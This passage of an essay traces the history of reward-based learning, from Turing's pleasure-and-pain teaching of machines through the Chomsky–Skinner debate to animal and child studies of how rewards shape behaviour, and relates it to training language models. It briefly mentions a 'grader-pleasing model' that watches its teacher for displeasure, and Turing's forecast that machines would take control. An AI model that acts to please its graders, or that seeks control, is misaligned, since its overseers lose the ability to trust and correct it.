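Turing was right to call this rough, because a teacher who may also stay silent conveys information by the timing of the signals. The teacher of the five-state machine gave three signals over nine actions. There are 84 ways to choose three moments out of nine and 8 ways to assign pleasure or pain to them, which makes 672 possible messages, or about 9.4 bits instead of 3. Scores on a scale also carry more information than a yes or no. These refinements raise the limit, but it is still low. A teacher who gave one reward or punishment every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to convey a billion bits.

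Turing's own example was "Casabianca", a forty-line poem by Felicia Hemans that generations of British children learned by heart. He imagined a child who could discover the words only by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and remarked that the child would end up very sore. The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters, including spaces. If each could be any of 26 letters or a space, the child would need at least 157 yes-or-no answers to identify the line, and with well-chosen questions about half of them would be blows.

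A child who already knows English would suffer much less. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per letter for a reader who can guess what comes next from the preceding text. By that estimate, the first line takes 30 or 40 answers. A child who had memorized a million poems, including this one, could identify the whole poem with twenty answers.

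The bound therefore limits only what the teacher conveys, and the pupil can end up knowing more. It is a much more serious problem for the strong form of the feedback-alone claim than for the weak form. A blank learner with no other source of information would have to get its values entirely from the signals. A pretrained model may already have learned many possible characters from human writing, and feedback might need to supply only enough bits to select one. The same counting applies to the judgments used to train language models today, though there it is hard to say how many bits a set of values requires.

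### Unemotional channels and the keys of 1951

Turing's remedy was to give the machine other inputs, which he called "unemotional" channels. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and then send orders through these channels. This would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments required, because a single typed sentence can carry more information than a hundred of them. The printed frames in Skinner's teaching machines were also a channel of this kind.

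One version of the child machine would have a built-in system of logic. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records as a fact that the teacher said it. It may also hold as a fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it infers that the order itself is well established. It is built to carry out any such order automatically, so it starts the homework without any reward. The machine obeys partly because of its construction and partly because it treats the teacher's statements as true, and Turing did not claim that rewards had taught it to do so.

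Turing returned to reward in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture from about 1951. He imagined a machine that keeps a record of everything it has said, heard and done, with indexes for finding similar situations. To make a choice, it looks up what it did in such situations before and whether the outcome was good or bad, so it needs some notion of a good outcome. Turing proposed to give a schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, but not to let the schoolmaster know in detail how the machine worked inside.

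Turing expected the machine to learn in time to treat other things as desirable or undesirable if they had regularly accompanied pleasure or pain. For instance, signs of anger in the schoolmaster might become so ominous that he no longer needed the cane. Turing presented this as progress in the machine's education, but it would also produce a machine that monitors its teacher for signs of displeasure, much as the grader-pleasing model does.

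### Did Turing take the idea from the behaviorists?

The documents suggest that Turing's definition of reward drew on the work of W. Ross Ashby, rather than on Thorndike's law of effect, which it closely resembles. Ashby was an English psychiatrist who was working out how a machine could adapt by trial and error. Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, quotes a letter in which Turing told Ashby that a computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" in the way Ashby had described, and that he had been hoping to make his machine do this. The website ashby.info dates the letter to November 1946 and calls it the first contact between the two men. Turing was thus thinking about selecting behavior by its results almost two years before he wrote about P-type machines. He knew Ashby's version when he wrote the letter, but his wording suggests that he already had the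 same hope before learning of it.

Envelope AMT/B/34 in the Turing Archive at King's College, Cambridge, contains five of Ashby's papers, including one from 1945 on adaptation by trial and error and one from 1950 on a mechanism that shows simple conditioning. The papers came from the estate of Robin Gandy, one of Turing's executors, so they may once have belonged to Turing. That does not establish when he received them or whether he read them, and the 1950 paper came too late to influence the P-type machine.

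None of this connects Turing with Skinner, Thorndike or Pavlov. The bibliography of his 1950 paper lists nine works, none by a psychologist. In the 1951 lecture, he compared the machine's notion of a good outcome to the psychologists' "pleasure principle", a term from Freud. He was also slow to read others' work on such subjects. According to an Archives Hub catalog entry, he later told Ashby that he had not yet read *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener's 1948 book on control in animals and machines. In an obituary quoted by Copeland and Proudfoot, the mathematician Max Newman, who knew Turing well, said that Turing preferred to work things out for himself.

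This is fairly weak evidence of independence, because Turing cited little and could have heard of the law of effect in conversation. But anyone who had attended an English school in the 1920s knew about rewards and punishments. He probably worked out the scheme himself from his knowledge of school, and perhaps from Ashby, rather than from the American laboratories.

Some philosophers, including Ned Block, call Turing a behaviorist for a different reason, because they read the imitation game as a behaviorist definition of intelligence. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland replies that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition, since he allowed that a machine might think and still fail the game. The dispute has little bearing on where Turing got the idea of training by reward.

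### Intelligence, obedience and values

Turing proposed using reward to make machines intelligent and to make them follow instructions. In the 1948 report, he called turning a machine into a universal machine "the extremest form of discipline", because such a machine carries out whatever program it receives. He thought intelligence also required initiative, which discipline alone would not produce. Obedience might count as a value in a limited sense, but whether an obedient machine acts well or badly depends on who gives the orders.

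Turing came closest to the subject of values at a Manchester philosophy seminar in October 1949, when someone asked whether a machine could be given a purpose. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, a set of rough notes from the discussion, he replied that trial and error could do this kind of thing, and described purpose as the use of previous combinations plus trial and error. The answer is too brief to be a theory, and a purpose in this sense may be no more than winning at chess. Greif observes that Turing, unlike Ashby, deliberately left aside the question of where a system's goals come from.

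The 1950 paper lists things that critics say no machine will ever do, including telling right from wrong. Turing's general reply was that people were judging by the very limited machines they had seen. He then discussed several items separately, such as making mistakes and enjoying strawberries and cream, but not telling right from wrong.

He did notice that the teacher's approval does not fully determine what the machine learns. He described learning as a search for behavior that satisfies the teacher, and thought that very many solutions would probably do so. Turing saw this as an advantage because a random search would soon find one of them, but it is a problem for anyone who cares which one the machine finds. He also expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine. Elsewhere in the paper, he mentions a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer that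 answered one sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to an untried number.

At the end of the 1951 lecture, Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass human powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not suggest that the schoolmaster's two keys, for pleasure and pain, could prevent this.

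## Chomsky's case against Skinner, 1957 to 1971

The linguist Noam Chomsky arrived at Harvard in 1951. He recalled in HiPhiLangSci's *Podcast episode 23* (2022) that the university was devoted to Skinner's behaviorism, which he found rigid and narrow. Many linguists held views similar to Skinner's. Leonard Bloomfield, the leading figure in the field, had taught that language came from training and habit, and that speakers produced anything new by analogy.

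Skinner lectured on language at Harvard in 1947 and expanded the lectures into *Verbal Behavior* (1957). Chomsky's *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) appeared in the journal *Language* and became more famous than the book. The journal reprinted the review in September 2024.

### Speech as operant behavior

Skinner defined verbal behavior as behavior that other people reinforce. A thirsty man can walk to a tap, or he can say "water" and have someone bring him a glass. The second method works only because a community has trained the listener to respond. Children learn verbal behavior by a kind of shaping. They start with more or less formless sounds, the people nearby reinforce some of them, and the sounds gradually take on the forms that get results in that community.

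Skinner classified utterances by their causes instead of their grammar. A mand (as in "command" and "demand") is an utterance that a characteristic consequence has reinforced, so the speaker produces it when deprived or threatened. "Pass the salt" is a mand if getting salt has reinforced it and the speaker now lacks salt. A tact (as in "contact") is an utterance that some object, event or property makes more likely, such as "fox" at the sight of a fox. He thought parents teach tacts because a child who can report on the world extends the parents' contact with it, for instance by calling them to the telephone. The same word can be a mand or a tact, as when a thirsty man says "water" to get a drink and another man says it because he has noticed a leak.

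Other classes cover repeating what someone has said, reading aloud, and answering "Paris" to "capital of France". Grammar falls mostly under the autoclitic, a response to the speaker's own other responses. Words such as "all" and "if" are autoclitics, and so is the order in which the speaker arranges the other responses.

*Verbal Behavior* consists of many everyday examples, each with an explanation in the vocabulary of conditioning. It reports no experiments of its own on speech, so its success depends on whether those explanations are good.

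### Two very different replies

Skinner received Chomsky's review in 1958 as a 55-page typescript from someone he had never heard of. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* extracts, he says that he read half a dozen pages, decided that Chomsky had missed the point, and stopped, which explains why he never answered it. He later conceded, in another of the foundation's extracts, that he had probably been shirking a responsibility, and he welcomed the answer that the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale published in 1970.

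MacCorquodale's *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* makes two general points. The first is that Skinner had offered a testable hypothesis, that speech obeys the laws already found for simpler behavior. The second is that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of behaviorist doctrines, some of which Skinner rejected. Chomsky had more or less admitted the second point in a 1967 preface to the review, where he wrote that he had meant to criticize behaviorist speculation about the mind in general and had picked Skinner's book as the most careful example of it.

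The review contains four main arguments, and the replies do better against some than others.

### 1. The laboratory terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory

In an experiment with a rat, the psychologist can specify beforehand that the stimulus is a light, the response is a lever press and the reinforcer is a pellet. Chomsky accepted the terms in that setting. Outside the laboratory, he argued, their technical meanings cover almost nothing that people say. Skinner could stretch the terms to cover everything people say, but they would then be new names for "refers to", "wants" and "believes".

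Skinner held that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the same person might have said "Tilted" or "Clashes with the wallpaper", or recalled a camping trip. Skinner could only say that a different property was in control in each case. We identify the property from the remark itself, so we can't use it to predict the remark.

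Chomsky found the same trouble with reinforcement. He accepted Skinner's definition for the study of schedules, but pointed out that it makes the law of effect a tautology, because it defines a reinforcer by its effect. He then collected Skinner's examples from the book, including a child alone in the nursery who reinforces himself by sounding like an airplane, and a writer who is reinforced by readers in later centuries. The writer will be dead by then, so "reinforcement" can hardly mean what it means for the rat. Chomsky concluded that "Y reinforces X" had come to mean only that X likes Y, wants it or hopes for it.

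The psychologist Paul Meehl had given a good answer to the charge of tautology in 1950. Once an experimenter knows that pellets strengthen lever pressing, she can predict that they will also strengthen some other response, such as pulling a chain, and that prediction could turn out false.

MacCorquodale replied to the painting example that a remark has many causes at once, including the listener and the speaker's history. If a companion has just asked which school the painter belonged to, "Dutch" becomes much more likely than "Tilted". An observer who doesn't know about the question will predict badly, but this shows only that the observer lacks information. The reply is sound, but the behaviorist must then find those causes independently of the remark, and Skinner seldom tried.

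Psychologists have run experiments on speech in which the response and the reinforcer are as definite as in experiments with rats. Chomsky himself mentions several dozen, in which the experimenter said "good" or "right" after a certain kind of utterance, such as a plural noun. In most of them, the speakers then produced more utterances of that kind, usually without noticing. So Chomsky's first argument shows that most of the explanations in *Verbal Behavior* use "reinforcement" without justification, but not that the idea is meaningless when applied to speech. Neither MacCorquodale nor Meehl can do much to defend Skinner's example of the writer reinforced by posthumous readers.

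Chomsky is less fair to Skinner on the strength of a response. Skinner lists loudness, speed and repetition among the signs of strength, and Chomsky infers that, on this view, the way to impress the owner of a painting must be to shriek "Beautiful!" over and over. But Chomsky also reports that Skinner knew loudness and pitch have other functions in speech.

### 2. Animals and children learn without reinforcement

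Chomsky cites an experiment by Hugh Blodgett in which rats that had explored a maze without any reward made far fewer errors once food was placed in it than rats that had never explored it. The first group had evidently learned the maze before there was any reward for doing so. Chomsky's other examples include monkeys that learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window, and young birds of some species that quickly come to follow a moving object they see at an early age, with no observable reward.

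Chomsky's human example is the young child of immigrants, who picks up a second language from other children in the street, without anyone carefully shaping the child's grammar, and speaks it perfectly. The parents never master its subtleties, despite strong motivation and constant practice.

MacCorquodale's complaint about mixed doctrines is strongest here. Many of these experiments were aimed at the theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive such as hunger. Skinner rejected that theory, as Chomsky notes in a parenthesis. To Skinner, a view from a window is a reinforcer if it keeps a monkey working. MacCorquodale and Meehl had themselves tried to reconcile the kind of learning Blodgett studied with drive reduction, and according to Chomsky they admitted that the results were not entirely satisfactory.

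Blodgett's rats are a harder case for Skinner than the monkeys, because nobody had identified a reinforcer in the maze. Skinner could say that exploring is itself reinforcing, but Chomsky replies in a footnote that no experiment could then count against him, since every action has some accompanying circumstance that he could call a reinforcer. This limits how far MacCorquodale can defend reinforcement as a testable hypothesis. Researchers can test a particular version by naming the reinforcer first and then seeing what happens without it, but they can't test the general claim that all speech depends on some reinforcer or other.

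Skinner made the general claim fairly plainly, since Chomsky quotes him as writing that differential reinforcement "shapes up all verbal forms". Chomsky also attacks the demand for "meticulous" training, but he traces it to two other psychologists, Neal Miller and John Dollard.

Behavior analysts, as psychologists in Skinner's tradition call themselves, have since found that ordinary social life contains more reinforcement than Chomsky's remarks about careful shaping suggest. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) describes an experiment by Michael Goldstein and colleagues with mothers and their eight-month-old infants. After a 10-minute baseline, the mothers spent 10 minutes smiling at their infants and moving toward them, without speaking. One group did this whenever the infant made a sound, while the other did it at times unconnected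 with the infant's sounds. The infants in the first group babbled more, and their sounds were of higher quality.

The second group makes this convincing because those infants also saw smiling mothers, so excitement or company alone can't explain the difference. The experimenters had also named the reinforcer beforehand, so it could be identified apart from its effect, as Chomsky demanded. The experiment shows that feedback improves babbling, and Chomsky had allowed that reinforcement plays a significant role. It doesn't show that infants would fail to learn without feedback. Sturdy and Nicoladis also report that in some cultures parents don't address children directly until the children start to speak, yet all typically developing children end up speaking. Those parents may still smile at a babbling infant, so this isn't a clean test, but it casts doubt on the idea that children strictly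 need parental shaping to learn to speak.

On necessity, then, Chomsky has the better of it. The behavior analysts are right that he underrated how much unplanned feedback children get.

### 3. People produce and understand sentences they have never met

An adult reading a newspaper can understand sentences they have never seen before and spot the misprints. A person conditioned to answer "Paris" to "capital of France" can make a sensible guess when first asked for the chief target of the German blitzkrieg. Behaviorists explained such cases by generalization, the same process that led Guttman's pigeons to peck at colors similar to the one they had been rewarded with food for pecking.

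For the pigeons, Guttman could measure closeness in nanometers. Chomsky asked what the corresponding measure would be for sentences. Compare

Struggling artists can be a nuisance.

Marking papers can be a nuisance.

"Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance" follow the same visible pattern. But if we replace "can be" with "is" or "are", the first becomes "Struggling artists are a nuisance" and the second "Marking papers is a nuisance", because the nuisance is the artists in the first and the marking in the second. A learner who generalized from the visible pattern would get one of them wrong. English speakers get both right, so they must be responding to a structure that is not on the surface.

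Chomsky proposed instead that each speaker has internalized a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language much as axioms generate theorems. We recognize a new sentence because our grammar generates it, whether or not it resembles anything we have heard.

Skinner explained new sentences as key words placed in a skeletal frame. With a thousand nouns, the frame "The ___ saw the ___" gives a million sentences, nearly all of them new to any given speaker. Sturdy and Nicoladis quote a textbook that dismisses Skinner on the ground that no child could experience all possible sentences. Skinner's defenders are right to reject that objection. Sturdy and Nicoladis add that young children's new constructions are often small variations on ones they have heard.

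Besides pointing out that speakers produce new sentences, Chomsky argued that sentences with the same frame can have different structures, as "struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" do. His review also notes that "friendly young dogs seem harmless" and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" have the same frame, though only the first is English. To answer him, a behaviorist would have to explain which similarities speakers use to generalize, and why they use those. Sturdy and Nicoladis suggest that parents' reinforcement may gradually produce syntax, and they want researchers to rule this out before proposing special mechanisms. That is a reasonable research program, but it doesn't answer Chomsky's objection until someone carries it out.

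### 4. The learner's own structure matters

A newly hatched thrush opens its beak when something jars the nest. Later it gapes at a moving object of a certain size, shape and position, and aims at the part corresponding to the parent's head. There is good evidence that this response matures without learning. But a psychologist who knew only how the bird behaved could plausibly, and wrongly, explain the response as gradually shaped by food, and could probably train a rat to do something similar.

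Chomsky used the example of the thrush to warn against reading too much into such stories about children. A child's early attempts at a word are crude, and later ones reproduce the complex sound features that matter in the language. Reinforcement might explain the improvement, but so might maturation. The fact that children in China learn Chinese and children in England learn English doesn't settle the matter either, because a brain could be built to work out the grammar of either language from its sentences.

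The caution that applied to the rat and the thrush also applies to what behavior analysts regard as Skinner's main success with language. *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* reports that *Verbal Behavior* led to much less basic research than his work with animals, but was fundamental to methods of treating language deficits in young children, especially those with developmental delays. If the methods help, reinforcement can teach parts of language to children who have not learned them in the usual way, but that would not show how other children learn them.

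MacCorquodale replied that complicated behavior need not come from a complicated mechanism, because simple processes can interact to produce it. He was right, so the complexity of speech alone does not show that people have an elaborate inborn grammar. But his reply does not explain how simple processes could account for the facts about artists and papers.

Skinner also never denied that heredity plays some part. He held, for instance, that parrots have no instinct to imitate, but that they instinctively find successful imitation reinforcing. Chomsky saw no difference between the two claims. One could equally say that a bird instinctively finds it reinforcing to build its nest in a certain way, and this would explain no less of the behavior by instinct. Skinner could accept inborn structure without contradiction, but he would then have to give up the claim, which Chomsky attributes to him,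 that the speaker's contribution is trivial.

### The poverty of the stimulus came later

Later accounts often credit the 1959 review with a stronger conclusion. *Late Language Emergence*, a literature review, says Chomsky's criticism of Skinner showed that linguistic competence goes far beyond what stimulus-response training could supply. This claim is close to the poverty of the stimulus argument, which Chomsky developed in the following decades and named in 1980.

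Chomsky argued that the speech children hear fits more than one grammar, yet they arrive at a particular one, so something in the child must select it. In the terms used for rewards, the data underdetermine the grammar, and the child's prior determines which one the child learns.

The standard illustration is how children learn to form questions. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" might conclude that speakers form a question by moving either the first "is" or the main clause's "is" to the front. Both rules give the same result for simple sentences, but for "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" If children rarely or never hear questions of this longer kind and still follow the second rule, they can't have learned from experience to prefer it.

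Chomsky had not argued this in 1959. He did write in his review that children construct a very abstract grammar quickly, and in much the same way whatever their intelligence, and that this suggests some special design. But he also wrote that the child's abilities might be largely innate or might develop through learning or maturation, and that no known evidence or argument supported any specific claim about the relative importance of feedback and the organism's own contribution. He even assumed that children learn from other people's corrections which strings of words are not sentences. Critics of Skinner later denied that such corrections are consistent, or that children pay much attention to them.

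Chomsky's review is mainly about reinforcement, so a theory that children learn language by listening could withstand most of its criticisms. The poverty of the stimulus argument applies to that theory too, because it concerns all the evidence available to the child.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what children hear. Hearing a single question of the longer kind would, in principle, eliminate the wrong rule. Some researchers answered Chomsky's claim that the input is too messy by pointing out that parents use a simplified "baby talk". That answer has not held up well in general, since parents in Western Samoa do not simplify their speech to young children, and the children still learn to talk. Sturdy and Nicoladis grant that English questions may require some mechanism found only in humans.

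Reinforcement is unlikely to fill this particular gap, since parents can't correct "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" if children never say it.

Even so, the argument shows only that the child brings some bias to the task. That bias might be specific to grammar or a more general way of looking for patterns. Chomsky came to favor a quite specific one. In an interview on chomsky.info, he compares the growth of the language faculty to that of the circulatory system or the liver.

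Linguists mostly sided with Chomsky, and textbooks often present him as the winner, as Sturdy and Nicoladis complain. The historical study *Skinner and Chomsky thirty years later* gives four reasons for the neglect of Skinner, including intellectual taste and the legacy of the 1960s. It doesn't include the quality of his arguments among them, but Skinner's arguments on grammar were worse than Chomsky's, so fashion can't be the whole explanation.

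### From language to values and social control

In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, Chomsky (1971) applied the same dilemma to *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*. He observed that language was the only part of human behavior Skinner had tried to analyze in detail. If that analysis failed, Skinner had little to support his claims about the rest of human conduct.

Skinner translated "You should read *David Copperfield*" into a prediction of reinforcement, as he did with the advice to tell the truth. Taken literally, this predicts that reading the novel will strengthen whatever behavior led to reading it, which is a strange thing to recommend. Chomsky thought Skinner meant it loosely, as a prediction that you will enjoy the book, and that this loose meaning had nothing to do with the laboratory.

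Chomsky made a similar objection to Skinner's statement that a person wants something if he acts to get it when the occasion arises. People sometimes act from duty to get things they don't want, and conscience can stop them from pursuing things they want. If Skinner replied that the dutiful person wants to do his duty, "wants" would cover every possible motive, and the theory couldn't distinguish someone who acts on a value from someone who acts on an appetite. This is a serious problem for an account of values, and it doesn't depend on any claim about grammar.

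Chomsky spent longer on persuasion. A doctor who argues well that smoking will kill you may change your behavior more than any reward would. Skinner described persuasion as pointing to stimuli associated with good consequences. Chomsky replied that if persuasion were only that, an argument would be just as persuasive with its steps in random order. Skinner had also written that we change verbal behavior, not opinions. Chomsky remarked that by this standard, a torturer who forces someone to keep repeating that the earth stands still has changed that person's mind.

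One of Chomsky's arguments here is weak. He claimed that if Skinner's thesis were true, there would be no point in reading Skinner's book, because it could change behavior only by reinforcing whatever had led people to read it. But Skinner's account includes cues as well as consequences, and a book can serve as a cue. People may follow written advice because following advice has been rewarded before. This behaviorist reply is fair and also covers some of the smoker's case, but it doesn't explain why a sound argument should persuade people when a scrambled one fails. Skinner explained deduction by saying that it depends on "a much longer verbal history", and Chomsky was right to find that inadequate.

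The most notorious passage in the essay concerns social control. Skinner wanted a world in which people seldom do anything that others would punish, and he treated the survival of a culture as a value. Chomsky imagined a well-run concentration camp where the inmates spy on one another and the crematoria smoke in the distance, so everyone behaves and nobody has to be punished. He said that Skinner was not advocating such a camp, but that nothing in Skinner's science counted against it. He also said the science was so empty that it would suit an anarchist as well as a Nazi.

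Chomsky's example of control by the threat of death is unfair to Skinner in one respect. Chomsky himself quotes Skinner as wanting a social environment "as free as possible of aversive stimuli", and a threat of death is an aversive stimulus even if nobody carries it out. A milder example in the same essay is much harder to answer. In it, the designers of a culture reserve good jobs and promotions for people who say what the designers approve of. Dissenters go without these rewards but are not punished. Skinner's preference for reward over punishment gives him no grounds to object to this, and neither does his appeal to the survival of the culture. Chomsky asked whether a culture that changes has survived or died, and whether we should want a thousand-year Reich to survive, and found no answer in Skinner.

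These objections concern which values a designer should choose. They don't settle whether rewards could instill those values, since a theory can correctly explain how people acquire values and still be useless for ranking them. Chomsky offered no experiments on whether rewards could do this. He accepted that threats and rewards can control what people do, and he thought a person who obeys under such pressure is still choosing to obey. He objected that Skinner had no evidence for any stronger claim. He suggested that people may have an inborn inclination toward free inquiry and productive work, which would make them hard for Skinner's designers to shape, but he said that scientists could not yet determine whether people have one.

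## What rewards taught animals and children, 1961 to 2019

Keller and Marian Breland, the animal trainers from Skinner's wartime pigeon project, later ran a company in Hot Springs, Arkansas, that trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. In 1951 they reported that Skinner's methods worked well outside the laboratory. In 1961, two years after Chomsky's review, they published an account of their failures.

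*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes an attempt to train a raccoon to drop coins into a piggy bank for a display. The Brelands first gave it food for picking up a coin, then only for putting the coin in a metal box. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds. When they required two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned nothing and delayed the food, and the Brelands abandoned the display.

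Pigs had a similar problem. The Brelands trained them to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each feeding. The pigs worked quickly at first, but after some weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and root at it again. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat in a day. Making it hungrier only strengthened the habit.

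The Brelands called this instinctive drift. When an animal has strong instinctive behaviors close to the trained response, its behavior gradually moves toward them, even if this delays or prevents the reward. Pigs root for food in nature, and a raccoon's rubbing may help it strip the shell from a crayfish. The law of effect predicts that rooting and rubbing would die out, because they postponed the food.

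The Brelands had no control groups, and they picked their examples from a much larger number of cases. They had also trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, with enough success to support a business, so drift limits conditioning but does not refute it. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought drift resembled Pavlov's kind of conditioning more than Skinner's. On their reading, the coin comes to signal food, so the animal starts to treat it like food. That would explain drift by a law of learning, but one in which consequences do not select the response. Raccoons and pigs did much the same task for the same kind of reward and developed different habits, so those habits must have come from the animals.

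In an interview on CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalled that many behavior analysts thought she and her husband had abandoned the field. Skinner thought so too at first, though he and the Brelands later reconciled. The Brelands still used conditioning every day, but they no longer assumed that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that species hardly differ, or that any response can attach to any stimulus about equally easily.

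### Which cue takes the blame

John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested a version of that last assumption on rats in 1966. Each time a rat licked a spout, it got saccharin-flavored water and set off a light and a noise. Some rats were then made ill with radiation or an injection of lithium, while others got a shock to the feet. Later, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but readily drank plain water that came with the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

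The reversal makes the experiment good because it rules out two simpler explanations. If tastes were just easier to notice than lights, both groups should have avoided the taste. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided both cues more. Several journals still rejected the paper, as Garcia (1981) recalled with some bitterness. He and his colleagues got the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues.

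However, the original experiment was flawed because it had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Illness might make a rat wary of any unfamiliar taste for a while, and shock might make it wary of any light or noise, even if the rat had not connected the two events. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but wear off within hours.

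They then designed an experiment that these effects could not explain. Each rat experienced either a light or a taste once, followed by either shock or illness. The next day it received the other treatment, so all these rats had been both shocked and ill by the time of the test. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if it had preceded shock, or the taste if it had preceded illness. Rats with the other two pairings showed no sign of learning. Domjan and another colleague found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, using the feel of cardboard instead of light because the pups' eyes had not opened. It is hard to see how pups that young could have learned the bias from experience.

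Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with the full design, about half of them from his own laboratory, which is a small number for a textbook result. But the controls are good, and they show that punishment alone does not determine what the learner associates it with. In the 1966 experiment, the taste, the light and the noise came before the illness equally often, but the rats associated the illness with the taste. Their prior determined what they learned, and it was a useful prior because what a rat eats is much more likely to make it sick than what it hears.

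### Awards for drawing

Children also have interests of their own, including in some of the things adults reward them for. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett, in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), studied 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise after they drew, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the markers out during free play. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised.

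Drawing had the same consequence in the first two groups, so a theory based only on consequences cannot explain why one group lost interest. A behaviorist could reasonably reply that the promise was a cue, and that the children drew less later because it was missing. But the children who never got an award had no such cue either, and they drew about twice as much. Lepper and colleagues thought that a child who draws for a certificate comes to see drawing as something one does for certificates, which they called overjustification.

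Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), applied the idea to helping, which is closer to a value. An adult at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and tried but failed to reach it, and the child could pick it up and hand it back. In one group, the adult rewarded each act of help with a cube that worked a jingling toy, saying "For this, you get a cube." In another, she thanked and praised the child, and in a third she just took the object and carried on. Once a child had helped five times, the experimenters stopped the rewards and praise and set up an attractive musical toy that the child had to leave to help.

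| What the adult had done earlier | Trials on which children later helped |
|---|---|
| Gave a cube | 53% |
| Praised the child | 81% |
| Did not respond | 89% |

Each group had only 12 children, so the percentages are rough, and only two of the 36 children stopped helping altogether. The experiment tests whether a disposition to help survives when the reward ends and helping means giving something up. It doesn't show what the children would have done unobserved, because the adult was still in the room. The children who got no response helped without a reward, so the cubes seem to have made helping depend on cubes for the children who received them.

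In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) found a similar effect with sharing. A child and a puppet worked together to release four marbles, of which three rolled to the child and one to the puppet. Some children earned small gifts for evening up the marbles. Once the gifts stopped, these children shared less than those who had received praise or no response. The effect also spread to a new situation. When the experimenter later gave each child six stickers, five of the 16 children in the gift group refused to give the puppet any, compared with one in the praise group and none in the no-response group. The puppet had handed out the gifts and then refused to give more, so the children might have been retaliating. In a second study, an adult gave the rewards instead, and the effect remained.

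Other results are less clear. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the helping experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of those who had received rewards stopped helping. This is weak evidence against undermining, since few children stopped completely in the original experiment either. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an older study in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. That study measured helping while the reward was still on offer, so it doesn't contradict the undermining effect, because rewards can increase a behavior while they last and still reduce it afterward.

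### The dispute over the meta-analyses

By the 1990s, psychologists had run more than a hundred experiments of this kind, mostly with puzzles and drawing, and they disagreed sharply about what the results showed overall. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who defended the use of rewards in schools, combined the results of about 100 of them in 1994. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they reported that rewards did harm only under a narrow set of conditions that teachers could easily avoid. Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996), asked whether the harm was real.

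Edward Deci, who had published one of the first undermining experiments in 1971, answered Cameron and Pierce in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments, written with Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), the three explain why their results differed so much from Cameron and Pierce's. Cameron and Pierce had combined dull tasks with interesting ones, although rewards can't reduce interest that people never had. They had also included some measurements taken while rewards were still available, and had discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with about 4% in the 1999 analysis.

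Both sides measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of −0.4 means that the average rewarded person later spends less free time on the task than about two-thirds of the people who got no reward. Lehtivuori's newer analysis of 142 randomized experiments, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (2023), found very similar figures for free-choice behavior after the rewards ended.

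| Reward | Deci and colleagues | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible rewards, all kinds | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Expected | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| Unexpected | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For doing the task well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Positive feedback, such as praise | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Lehtivuori followed the same method and presumably drew on many of the same experiments, so the agreement is limited confirmation. The effects are also much weaker when researchers ask people how interesting they find the task instead of watching what they do.

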